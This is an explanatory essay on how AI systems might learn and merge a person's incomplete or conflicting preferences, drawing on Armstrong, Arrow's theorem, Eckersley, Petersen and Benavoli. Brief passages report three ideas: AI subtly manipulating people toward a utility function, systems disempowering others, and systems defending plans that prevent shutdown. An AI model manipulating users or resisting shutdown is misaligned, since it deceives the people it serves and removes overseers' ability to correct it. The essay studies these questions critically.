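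In the sorting model, he adds a second robot. Before work starts, the first robot doesn't care which of them sorts the objects. Once work is under way, it wants to achieve at least as much as the other robot, and after that it again doesn't care who does the rest. One utility function that fits these preferences is the smaller of the robot's own score and the average of both scores. If its own score is 3 and the other's is 7, the utility is 3, and only its own work can raise it. If the scores are reversed, the utility is 5, and either robot can raise it.

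The robot's answers before and during the work therefore conflict. If it has a meta-preference for following its later views, the procedure uses those, even if the robot predicts them wrongly. By the robot's own standards, this corrects a mistake. But the system may then act on preferences the robot doesn't yet have and would deny having.

### Preferences about their own weight

Meta-preferences that refer to themselves don't fit into Armstrong's levels. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it could raise its own weight, while "I want complexity in my values" is also simple and could lower its own.

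Suppose a meta-preference starts with a weight of 1 and changes its own weight. If each new weight is 1 minus the current weight, the weight alternates between 1 and 0, although ½ would be stable because 1 − ½ = ½. If each new weight is 1 plus the current weight, the weight grows without limit and no value is stable. Excluding such self-referential loops also excludes preferences that people may have.

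Armstrong thinks that some version of logical uncertainty (assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved) could handle the formal paradoxes. He worries more about people's tendency to reject imposed values, because that tendency is close to a preference against any utility function a merging procedure produces.

One suggestion is to involve the person in building the function, so that she is more likely to accept it. Armstrong also says that we might want the AI system to subtly manipulate her towards it if we were confident the function was safe. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would have even more reason to rebel, and that it would be better to let them change the function and learn from the results. The objection seems right, particularly because Armstrong limits the system to brief prompts to stop it from changing people's values.

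### Whether anyone has tried it on people

Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on human data. Armstrong illustrated it with the imaginary robot and, in January 2020, with *Star Wars*. In April 2020, he published a post titled "Databases of human behaviour and preferences?"

He had noted in the robot model that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He returned to the problem in April 2021 with "A possible preference algorithm", which refers to the robot model and to his definition of a partial preference as a rule that makes worlds worse. By his AXRP interview in September 2022, he was working on concept extrapolation, which concerns the extension step more than the merging.

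The combining step has been used more in practice, through HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues tried on three real datasets, including Netflix film ratings. In the Netflix data, more than 99% of possible ratings were missing because most viewers had rated few films. But when the researchers pooled all viewers' ratings, fewer than 0.22% of film pairs lacked a comparison, so there was little risk of the films splitting into groups with no comparisons between them.

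One person's partial preferences would be much sparser. Linking 1,000 situations takes at least 999 judgments, and checking those links takes more. The Netflix data also can't show how well the method handles conflicts within one person. Each viewer rated films in stars, and the differences between one viewer's ratings always add up to zero around a loop, so any cycles in the pooled data come from combining different viewers.

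A test on people would also need reliable weights. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people have trouble using a scale consistently when some things matter hundreds of times more than others, and may not notice their inconsistency. The formula uses the weights directly, so someone who gave a weight of 10 to a judgment that deserved 1,000 would get a utility function that badly undervalued it.

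Better machine learning might help find the judgments. A reader of *Ultra-simplified research agenda* compared understanding people's minds to recognizing pictures of cats, which general methods do better than custom-built ones. Armstrong agreed that general methods might work if developers trained them on the right data, but added that they wouldn't solve the problem of underdefined preferences. A system that could read every judgment in someone's mind would still have to decide where to put the groups that none of those judgments link.

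## Why values from different domains resist a common scale

The hardest groups of judgments to link are often about different areas of life. A woman may be able to rank towns by how healthy she would be there, and by how good her friendships would be, without knowing how much health she would give up for better friendships. Neither ranking gives this exchange rate between the two values, because each covers only one of them. The same problem arises with fairness, beauty and anything else she cares about.

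### How a change of scale reverses a ranking

Suppose a woman is choosing between a coastal town and a city. The town has a utility of 10 for her health and 6 for her friendships. The city has 4 for health and 10 for friendships. If we add these up, the town has the higher total, 16 to 14.

But utilities have no natural unit. If we double her friendship utilities, to 12 and 20, they represent her views on friendship just as accurately. The city now wins by 24 to 22, although she hasn't changed her mind. The coast should win if a point of friendship (on the original scale) is worth less than 1.5 points of health to her, and the city if it is worth more. Neither utility function contains this exchange rate.

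Other formulas also give results that depend on how the utilities are scaled. If we multiply the utilities instead of adding them, the choice of unit no longer affects which place wins, but the choice of zero point does. The coast wins by 60 to 40 on the original numbers, and the city wins by 20 to 10 if we subtract 5 from both friendship utilities. We could also judge each place by the lower of its two utilities, much as Armstrong suggested for identity preferences. The coast then wins by 6 to 4, but tripling the health utilities makes the city win by 10 to 6. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* finds versions of the exchange rate problem both in a smoothed minimum of this kind and in an imagined parliament where ethical theories vote.

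### Three ways to set the scale

One way to set the scale is to give every value the same range, so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. With only the coast and the city on the list, this always produces a tie. With a third place on the list, the winner can depend on what that place is like:

| Third place on the list | Coast | City | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted town (health 0, friendship 9) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
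| Remote island (health 8, friendship 0) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Adding the polluted town to the list widens the range for health, so each point of health counts for less and the city ranks first. Adding the island instead widens the range for friendship, so each point of friendship counts for less and the coast ranks first. She would not move to either the town or the island, yet which one is on the list changes where she goes. We could avoid this by measuring the range over every life she might lead instead of the places on the list, but the weight of a mild cold would then depend on the worst illness we could think of.

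Another method rescales every value to have the same variance across the options, which makes rare differences count for a lot. Suppose a diner is choosing among 100 restaurants. One has an ugly front, and 50 others serve food that makes her ill. The gap between an ugly front and a pleasant one is then about 10 standard deviations, while the gap between food that makes her ill and food that doesn't is only 2. A system using this scale would choose a restaurant that makes her ill over the one with the ugly front.

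Asking the person for her exchange rates seems better because it uses her own views, but a rate that suits one situation may not suit another. Eckersley gives the example of someone who cares about both total and average wellbeing. Suppose she picks a rate that makes the two count equally when the population is 8 billion. If new technology let the population grow to 800 billion, the average would supply only about 1% of the score, so it would barely affect the system's decisions even though she cares about it.

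Money is an unreliable common scale for values, although people already use it to trade very different things. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that measuring preferences by what people would pay favors the rich, to whom each dollar tends to matter less. The same problem can arise within one life. If a woman would have paid $50 to visit a friend when she was a poor student, and would pay $500 for a concert now that she is a well-paid lawyer, it doesn't follow that the concert matters ten times as much to her. Pivato also points out that objective measures of health, freedom and relationships don't solve the problem, because someone still has to combine them into a single index.

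Often a rough rate is enough, though. If the woman choosing where to live is sure only that a point of friendship is worth between 0.5 and 1.2 points of health, she should still move to the coast. Pivato shows that even very crude comparisons of wellbeing between people can rule out many options that would otherwise remain. For example, we can tell that someone who is safe and healthy is better off than someone dying of a hemorrhagic fever without measuring either person's wellbeing precisely. The same should be true of comparisons between one person's values, but a rough rate won't settle close calls. If her range ran from 1 to 2, it would leave the coast and the city unranked.

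### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Perhaps we could do without exchange rates between values and use only the ranking of the options under each value. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how a society could turn its members' rankings into a single ranking. We can ask the same question about one person, with that person's values in place of the society's members.

Merging one person's values differs from merging many people's in two important ways. We can ask a person how she would trade one of her values against another, but nobody experiences two people's lives from the inside. Also, values aren't owed fair treatment as people are. A merged ranking that always favored her health and ignored her friendships might misrepresent her, but it wouldn't be unfair to anyone.

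Arrow's conditions, as Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, and *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) state them, become the following when we apply them to one person:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works however her values rank the options.
- **Unanimity:** if one option is better than another on every value, it is better overall.
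- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall ranking of two options depends only on how each value ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no single value whose preferences always prevail.

The overall ranking must also be complete and transitive. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions if there are at least two values and three options. The proof is short when there are only two values and neither contains ties:

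1. Suppose the coast is better for her health, the city is better for her friendships, and the rule ranks the coast higher overall. Since irrelevant alternatives can't matter, the rule must do this whenever the two values conflict in this way.
2. Now add a village. Suppose the order for health is coast, city, village, and the order for friendship is city, village, coast. The coast beats the city by step 1, and the city beats the village because it is better on both values. So the coast beats the village.
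3. The coast is better than the village only for her health. Health must therefore prevail whenever the values conflict in this way over the coast and the village.
4. Repeating this with other orders extends the result to every pair, which makes health a dictator.
5. If the rule had ranked the city higher in step 1, friendship would have become the dictator. If it had declared a tie, step 2 would still have put the coast above the village. Health would then have prevailed everywhere, including between the coast and the city, so there couldn't have been a tie.

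A designer has to give something up, and few would give up unanimity. The rule could instead work only for some patterns of rankings. Pini and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that deciding each comparison by majority produces no cycles if any three options include one that is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last. For example, if health, friendship and beauty each rank three places to live, one of them a city, there is no cycle as long as none of them ranks the city last. But we have no reason to expect a person's values to fit such a pattern.

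In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) address a related problem about "extended preferences", which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. They recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which equal ranges also violate, as the polluted town and the island showed. Without this condition, whoever draws up the list of options can change the result by adding places that nobody would choose.

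The theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. If it receives utilities on a common scale, adding them up meets all the other conditions. The totals for the coast and the city don't change when we add a village, and a large enough advantage on either value can prevail. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes the general point that a group's possible overall rankings depend on what information we have for comparing its members. Utilities without a common scale wouldn't be enough, because we could double the numbers for one value and reverse the result. So a common scale avoids the theorem only because someone has already set the exchange rates between the values.

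Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that different people's preferences can't be compared and that voters need a reason to be honest, and AI systems may not face either constraint. Honesty isn't one of Arrow's conditions, although it matters in a related theorem about strategic voting. The inability to compare preferences is a real constraint, and it can affect one person's values as well as a group's.

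### What survives when rankings may have gaps

The merged ranking could also be incomplete. The simplest rule that allows this is the Pareto rule, which ranks one option above another only if all the values agree. Pini and colleagues point out that it satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives without a dictator. In their example, someone who wants a large, cheap apartment can't rank 80 square meters for €100,000 against 50 square meters for €60,000, and the Pareto rule leaves the pair unranked.

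The overall ranking leaves two options unranked whenever two values conflict over them, even when the choice is as easy as the one between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each value is what Pini and colleagues call a "weak dictator", meaning that the overall ranking never reverses a preference based on that value, though it may leave the pair unranked.

They also prove that vetoes are hard to avoid. Suppose the overall ranking can have gaps in the middle, but the options at the top must be exactly as good as each other, so that a system could pick any of them. With at least two values and three options, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives then gives at least one value a veto. The same is true if the requirement applies to the bottom of the ranking instead. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves a slightly stronger version, in which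 the separate rankings must also meet this requirement. Arrow's problem therefore disappears only if we accept gaps among both the best and the worst options.

Some gaps in preferences exist only because nobody has asked the relevant question. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, distinguish these gaps from true incomparability. They call an option a necessary winner if nothing beats it however the missing answers turn out, and a possible winner if nothing beats it for at least one set of answers. Once the two lists of winners match, no more questions are needed. Finding the lists can be extremely slow under some voting rules, but it is fast under rules like the Pareto rule, where the ranking of two options depends only on how each value ranks them and doing better on a value never makes an option lose.

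Each value may also have gaps of its own. The woman may not know how to weigh pain against mobility when she judges her health, so several utility functions for health fit her equally well. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, studies this problem for groups whose members have incomplete preferences. He shows that no sensible rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, rank every pair of options, and obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for gambles. A sensible rule here is one that treats two options as tied if they are equal under every utility function, but doesn't treat all options as tied.

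The proof works by making the options symmetrical. Suppose the coast is anywhere from 1 point worse to 3 points better than the city for her health, depending on which function we use. We widen this range until it runs from 3 points worse to 3 points better, and do the same for her other values. Swapping the coast and the city would now change nothing, so a rule that has to rank every pair must rank them equally. Danan shows that the tie remains when we narrow the ranges again. The same argument works for any two options, so the rule must rank all options equally.

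A system can then handle the problem in two main ways. It can accept gaps in its ranking and use a multi-utility representation that covers every acceptable combination of weights and utility functions. Or it can judge each option by the least favorable combination, which always gives an answer but violates the independence axiom. Danan also describes a two-stage rule that uses the multi-utility ranking where one exists and the least favorable combination elsewhere.

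### From impossibility theorems to uncertain objectives

Eckersley thinks AI systems that make high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function at all. His argument starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible principles conflict. We can see why by comparing four populations:

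- **A:** a million people with superb lives.
- **B:** the same million with slightly better lives, plus a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **C:** as many people as in B, all equally well off, with lives slightly better than those of the worst-off people in B.
- **D:** as many people as in C, all slightly better off than in C, but still with lives barely worth living.

B seems at least as good as A, because it improves every existing life and adds only lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B if the added group is large enough, because everyone in C is equally well off and the vast majority are better off than in B. D is better than C, since everyone is better off. But most people would say that A is at least as good as D. These judgments form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them all.

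Eckersley concludes that a system should represent such judgments as uncertain. If it uses a partial ordering, it must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three would settle the fourth by transitivity. The first three judgments, for example, together imply that D is better than A.

A system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of violating each judgment add up to at least 1. At least one judgment therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. In general, for a cycle of n + 1 judgments, at least one has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1) of being violated.

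Collecting more human feedback wouldn't remove the cycle. Eckersley points out that if people hold these principles, their answers to pairwise questions will reflect the conflict, and a system that turns those answers into a utility function must violate some of the principles.

These results are correct, but they support a narrower conclusion than his. The theorem is about populations, and he extends it to values such as freedom, knowledge and fairness mainly by conjecture. Some impossibility results exist for fairness in algorithms, but having several values doesn't guarantee a cycle. The woman choosing where to live lacks an exchange rate between health and friendship, but her principles about them don't contradict each other, and any rate would give her a consistent ranking.

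Someone could also resolve the conflict by giving up a principle. Some philosophers accept that A is worse than a large enough population with lives barely worth living. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build this view into a system while people disagree so much about it. That is a good reason for caution when a system acts for everyone, but a weaker one when it represents one person who has thought about the question and made up her mind.

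Of his two proposals, assigning probabilities to complete rankings fits the view that she has a correct ranking we don't know, while a partial ordering can represent her having no ranking. He admits that the biggest difficulty with partial orderings is knowing how a system should act on them.

Finally, Eckersley conjectures that powerful AI systems with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will nearly always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten many different goals. He proves neither claim. The second seems doubtful, because controlling more resources might help a system that is uncertain between two goals achieve both.

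### How people settle conflicts in practice

Many organizations use fixed weights. Eckersley mentions the quality-adjusted life-year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to combine length and quality of life. Fixed weights are consistent, and anyone can inspect and criticize them. But they give a definite answer even when the person has none, as with the patient who couldn't rank two treatments.

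Ranking values by strict priority avoids the need for exchange rates. Under the lexicographic rule that Pini and colleagues describe, the most important value determines the choice, and the next is used only to break ties. If health came first, the woman would have to leave all her friends for a town with only slightly cleaner air. Exact ties are rare when measurements are fine, so her other values would hardly ever count. The rule works better for a few firm limits than for everyday choices.

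A third approach is to write down principles and let someone judge how they apply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this leaves to the judgment of the people who compare chatbots' answers. For example, a user who feels tired and can't concentrate could get an answer that is accurate, refers him to a doctor, or calms him down. A rater who picks one of these is deciding which principle matters most, but the label doesn't record why.

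Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two public datasets in which people compared pairs of answers for safety. For each pair, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favored neither answer.

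When the principles agreed, the human label still went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14% to 20%, depending on whether people were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The 21 principles came from a different project, so the raters may have had good reasons that weren't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers. Its own choices went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but that figure compares them with its own judgments.

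Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a priority weight to see which ones prevailed in conflicts. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, with principles in place of answers. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle prevailed in every conflict, so the labels didn't follow a strict order of priority.

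However, these weights measure how often a principle wins, with a slight breach counting as much as a severe one, so they aren't exchange rates. They also combine many raters' labels, so a principle that wins 60% of its conflicts might be one that each person weighs carefully or one that 60% of people always put first.

Reward models trained on these labels learned similar priorities to people, ordering 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently. The two language models then trained with those reward models ordered 44% to 71% of the pairs differently from people. But those language models may simply have been bad at comparing answers. In three of four tests, they went against the principles more than half the time even when all the principles agreed.

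OpenAI combines strict priority with judgment in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

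This order of priority settles whose instructions count, but it doesn't determine how to weigh values such as honesty and care against each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values are "frequently in conflict". OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, but it limits how much they may decide for the user. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but she decides how to weigh her anger against her deeper commitments. The model shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

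When models do have to judge a conflict, much depends on the document's examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model can learn an exchange rate from an example only if a different rate would have changed the answer. If a town were better than the city for both health and friendship, her choosing it would not show how she trades one against the other.

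## Choosing well when preferences stay incomplete

Examples and follow-up questions can teach a system some of a person's exchange rates, but gaps remain wherever the person has no rate to give. Armstrong would fill these gaps to give the system one complete utility function. The alternative is to leave them open and find another way for the system to act.

### Why Armstrong wants one utility function

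Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability, since he thinks a self-modifying AI system is more likely to keep one unchanged. A system with looser preferences might drift until it reached a stable state that nobody had chosen. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long anyway, so he would rather choose the end point deliberately.

His other reason, that utility functions are easy to move between systems, is a weak argument for having only one, since a list of them is about as easy to copy. A reader of his proposal added that some goals are hard to convert into a utility function. For example, someone who wants a robot to accept correction may have a test that scores how the robot makes decisions. Turning this test into a utility function over states of the world takes several conversions, and each can introduce errors.

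The stability argument is stronger, but it needs an explanation of why a system would rewrite its incomplete preferences. One possible reason is that the gaps make the system lose things it values.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than when they started. The victim usually has cyclic preferences. For example, the shopper with three boxes of ornaments would pay a cent to swap box 3 for box 2, another cent to swap box 2 for box 1, and a third cent to swap box 1 for box 3.

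Gaps in preferences allow a subtler version, which Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, attributes to the philosopher Martin Peterson. Suppose a system trades on behalf of Sartre's student and has secured him a useful post in the Free French forces. It swaps this post for permission to stay with his mother, then swaps that permission for a less useful post. He has no preference about either swap, but he ends up with a worse post than he started with. The system might then pay to get the better post back and repeat the swaps.

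The argument that gaps are therefore irrational has four premises:

1. The student prefers the more useful post to the original one, and can't rank either against staying.
2. If he has no preference between two options, the system may swap one for the other.
3. Whether a swap is allowed depends only on the two options in it, and not on what the system held before or could get later.
4. Rational preferences never allow a series of trades that foreseeably ends in a loss.

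Complete preferences would protect him. If he were indifferent between the more useful post and staying, he would prefer staying to the original post, so the system would refuse the second swap.

Unlike the shopper, whose preferences require every trade she makes, the student has preferences that only permit his trades. Sami Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that when an agent knows what each choice leads to, its preferences can force it into a loss only if they contain a cycle like the shopper's. This is true even if the agent never looks ahead. The case against preference gaps therefore depends on what the student's preferences permit, which premises 2 and 3 address.

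### Remembering what was passed up

Petersen rejects premise 3 and proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans still open to it and rules out any that is worse than another. It may follow any remaining plan that isn't worse than one it could have followed earlier. So once the system has given up the more useful post, it won't accept the original one, and the student stays at home. The rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, because it only narrows down options that the agent doesn't rank.

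Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. The proof also covers chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result holds without this condition if the agent works backwards from the last decision.

This reply defeats the money pump, and it requires only that the system have a plan or a memory. Someone who gave up a good job to look after a parent would probably turn down a worse version of the same job a week later, and she could do so without working out how much her career is worth compared with her family.

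Unexpected offers are harder to handle. Suppose the system gave up the better post because it thought no more offers were coming, and then the original post became available. The rule makes it choose to stay, although the student doesn't rank these two options. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, the choice among the classes' best options always stays open.

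The student's options may not fall into such classes. In the earlier example with two utility functions, he preferred a much better post to both staying and the original post, but he couldn't rank those two against each other. Under a weaker result that does cover him, the choice stays open among options that are incomparable with each other and that no other option beats.

### What a system gains by filling its gaps

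Another way to avoid the money pump is to reject premise 2 and swap only for something better. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, show that this policy can have drawbacks. They imagine sharing a pizza, where each of them can veto any change of topping. The two can also represent two utility functions within one person.

| Topping | Utility for Wentworth | Utility for Lorell |
|---|---|---|
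| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose Wentworth and Lorell are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. If they have anchovy, someone offers pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. But if both agree in advance to give up their vetoes, they get anchovy or pepperoni instead of mushroom or anchovy. Wentworth's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2 and Lorell's from 2 to 2.5.

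Giving up both vetoes doesn't always help both of them. If they start with anchovy 80% of the time, it lowers Lorell's average from 2.6 to 2.2. They can solve this by drawing lots, so that Lorell loses his veto with a probability of only 1/4. They then get anchovy as often as before, and a 20% chance of mushroom becomes a 20% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever someone prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. The student is in this position. They conclude that a system with such gaps has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, which would support Armstrong's claim about stability.

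They also list several weak points. For example, the two of them might disagree about which offers to expect. A more serious problem is that they look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. If they looked ahead throughout, they could compare whole plans:

| Plan | Average for Wentworth | Average for Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both swaps | 2 | 2.5 |
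| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Accepting both swaps is better for both of them than refusing both, so an agent following Petersen's rule would never refuse both. None of the other three plans beats another, so the agent can avoid the loss without ranking them.

### Acting as if the gaps were filled

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. The pizza example supports this. Accepting only anchovy matches Lorell's ranking, and accepting only pepperoni matches Wentworth's. Accepting both swaps matches a ranking of pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. Refusing both is the only plan that fits no complete ranking with pepperoni above mushroom.

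Petersen already addressed this worry in the article, with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have walked towards the hay. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that an agent facing the same options again might choose differently, which a fixed preference would rule out.

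Wentworth is more interested in what the agent does after it picks. The dispute began when the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed giving AI systems gaps in their own preferences about when they are shut down, so that they won't spend resources preventing or causing shutdown. If a system picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then defended that plan, it would hardly matter that it could have picked another. Petersen accepts that gaps alone don't prevent this and relies on the other requirements in Thornley's proposal.

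Wentworth's objection is less damaging for a system that acts on a person's behalf. The system's behavior may match some utility function, but nobody has to merge her values into that function first. The system only has to rule out plans that are worse by her own standards, and she can choose among the rest.

The system should also record where a preference is missing. Suppose the student stays at home and decides a week later that he wants to fight. His new view would contradict a complete ranking with staying on top, but it would be consistent with a record that he had no preference. This also weakens Armstrong's argument, because making a ranking permanent is an advantage only if the ranking is right.

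### Rules for picking an option

A system that leaves preferences incomplete still needs a rule for choosing. To compare the main rules, suppose the student can also work for the Resistance near his home. Compared with staying out of the war, this is 3 points better for the fight and 2.5 points worse for his mother, since the police might search her house. As before, he accepts any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the fight.

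| Option | Value with weight 0.4 on the fight | Value with weight 0.6 on the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 0 |
| Original post | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| More useful post | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Local Resistance work | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The most permissive rule is to pick any undominated option, which is one that no available option beats. This excludes only the original post.

Prospectism, which the philosopher Caspar Hare proposed in 2010, allows an option if it is best under some completion of the person's preferences. A completion is a complete ranking that keeps all the preferences she has. If the only completions we count are those based on weights the student accepts, prospectism also excludes the local work. Staying is best when the weight on the fight is below about 0.44, the more useful post is best above that, and the local work is never best. This may not be an improvement, because a conflicted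 person may reasonably want a compromise. If we count any complete ranking that keeps her preferences, the local work is allowed again, because some such ranking puts it first.

Prospectism gives more guidance about gambles. If one coin toss offers improved versions of the same two prizes as another, the first has higher expected utility under every completion, so prospectism requires choosing it.

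Peterson used his money pump to attack prospectism, since each swap is best under some completion. Kaivanto responds by counting each completion as one vote. If the only options are the two posts and staying, three rankings put the more useful post above the original one. The more useful post comes first in two of them and staying comes first in the third, so the vote favors joining.

This gives a definite answer and blocks the money pump, but the answer depends on how many options we list. If we add eight posts, each worse than the last and all worse than the original, the more useful post comes first in ten of the eleven possible rankings. That is a much larger share than before, although the student's best options haven't changed. Kaivanto also argues that choosing the more useful post gives better than even odds of getting the option with the higher utility, but this helps only if the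 student has a hidden ranking to guess at.

A system could instead keep the status quo unless every utility function favors a change. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind in the 1980s. Under it, the student would stay at home, because he already lives there. If he had already enlisted in the original post, he would move to the more useful post and never go home. The rule is predictable and safe from the money pump, but it can miss gains, as the pizza example showed.

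The cautious rule is to judge each option by the utility function least favorable to it. Utility functions have no natural zero, and the choice this rule gives can depend on where we set it. The table measures everything from staying, so staying has the best worst case, at 0. If we measure from the more useful post instead, its worst case is 0 and staying's is −1.4, so under the same rule he should enlist. Caution is more helpful when one of the options could cause a clear disaster, such as a death.

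Under all these rules, the student shouldn't take the original post when the more useful one is available. Beyond that, the answer depends on the choice of rule, the starting point or the zero. This hardly matters for choices like the one between Lisbon and Barcelona. But tossing a coin over whether the student leaves his mother seems wrong, which is a reason for the system to ask him.

### When asking is the better policy

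Benavoli and colleagues study when a robot should defer to a person, using a game about human oversight in which the robot can also act or do nothing. In their version with incomplete preferences, the person has several utility functions and allows the robot's plan only if it is better than the status quo. The researchers compare the robot's options by expected value under each function.

Suppose there are two functions, and the status quo is worth 0 on both. The robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 2 on both functions, or −3 on the first and −1 on the second. Acting at once is worth −0.5 on average on the first function and 0.5 on the second. If the robot defers, the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 1 on average on both functions. Deferring is therefore the best choice under either function.

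Now suppose the robot knows that the plan is worth 2 on the first function and −1 on the second. The person can't rank the plan against the status quo, so if the robot defers, she stops the plan and gets 0 on both. Acting at once is better on the first function and worse on the second, so neither choice beats the other.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes and can report gaps in her preferences. If she does make mistakes, deferring is always worse for a robot that knows her utilities, and may or may not be better for one that doesn't.

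If a person makes no mistakes and her preferences are complete, deferring to her is always optimal for an uncertain robot. The guarantee is weaker when her preferences have gaps. Under the theorem, the robot may then ask her but doesn't always have to. The strongest reason to ask is that the robot may be wrong about her values. If it has correctly identified a gap, asking in this game has the same result as keeping to the status quo. A real person might make up her mind when asked, but the game doesn't include that possibility.

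Asking also takes time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person has a single utility function and the robot is penalized for sending messages, a robot that is certain of her utilities never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. They advise people who want to stay in charge not to impose this penalty. But a person's time is limited whether or not the robot takes it into account. Benavoli and colleagues also expect a robot to defer more often when it has to learn several utility functions, because it will be less certain about them.

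A system that asked about every gap in a person's preferences might have to ask about nearly every choice. Suppose she has five values, each equally likely to favor either of two options, independently of the others. All five would agree about only 6% of pairs. If she accepted every possible weighting of her values, the other 94% would be incomparable. With ten values, 99.8% of pairs would be incomparable. Real people rule out many extreme weightings, which closes some of these gaps, but a system would still need to save its questions for high-stakes choices.

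Sometimes an AI system also has no time to ask. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. The same may be true of some systems used in trading, medicine and war.

One solution is to ask people to choose a policy in advance. Wang describes research on how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers nationwide gives the sickest patients a fairer chance, but longer journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, such as ranking patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They excluded any rule that did worse than another on some goals and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once they have chosen, software can allocate each liver without asking anyone. The rule sets an exchange rate between fairness and distance, but accountable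 people have chosen it for one purpose and can change it.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role rather than aim to satisfy preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow those of a good assistant. They deny that rational agents must maximize expected utility, but they still consider learning a reward function suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off one value against another.

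This approach removes some of the pressure to fill gaps in a person's preferences. A good human assistant doesn't need to know whether the student should enlist. She can find out what each post involves, tell him that one is clearly better than the other, and leave the decision to him. If he wants a train ticket and doesn't care which of two trains he takes, she can pick one. Her role determines which decisions are hers to make, and she can follow it without knowing how he trades one value against another.

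Wang replies that norms conflict too. For example, a good doctor should be honest and spare patients needless distress, but sometimes there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. Wang also expects preference data to remain important because it is abundant, and worries that the alternatives rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic.

Roles are useful even though their norms can conflict, because some norms cover what to do when others conflict, such as asking the patient how much she wants to know. These norms won't settle every case, and people may disagree about them too, but it is often easier to agree on who should decide than on the decision itself.

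### Whether a system may resolve a hard choice itself

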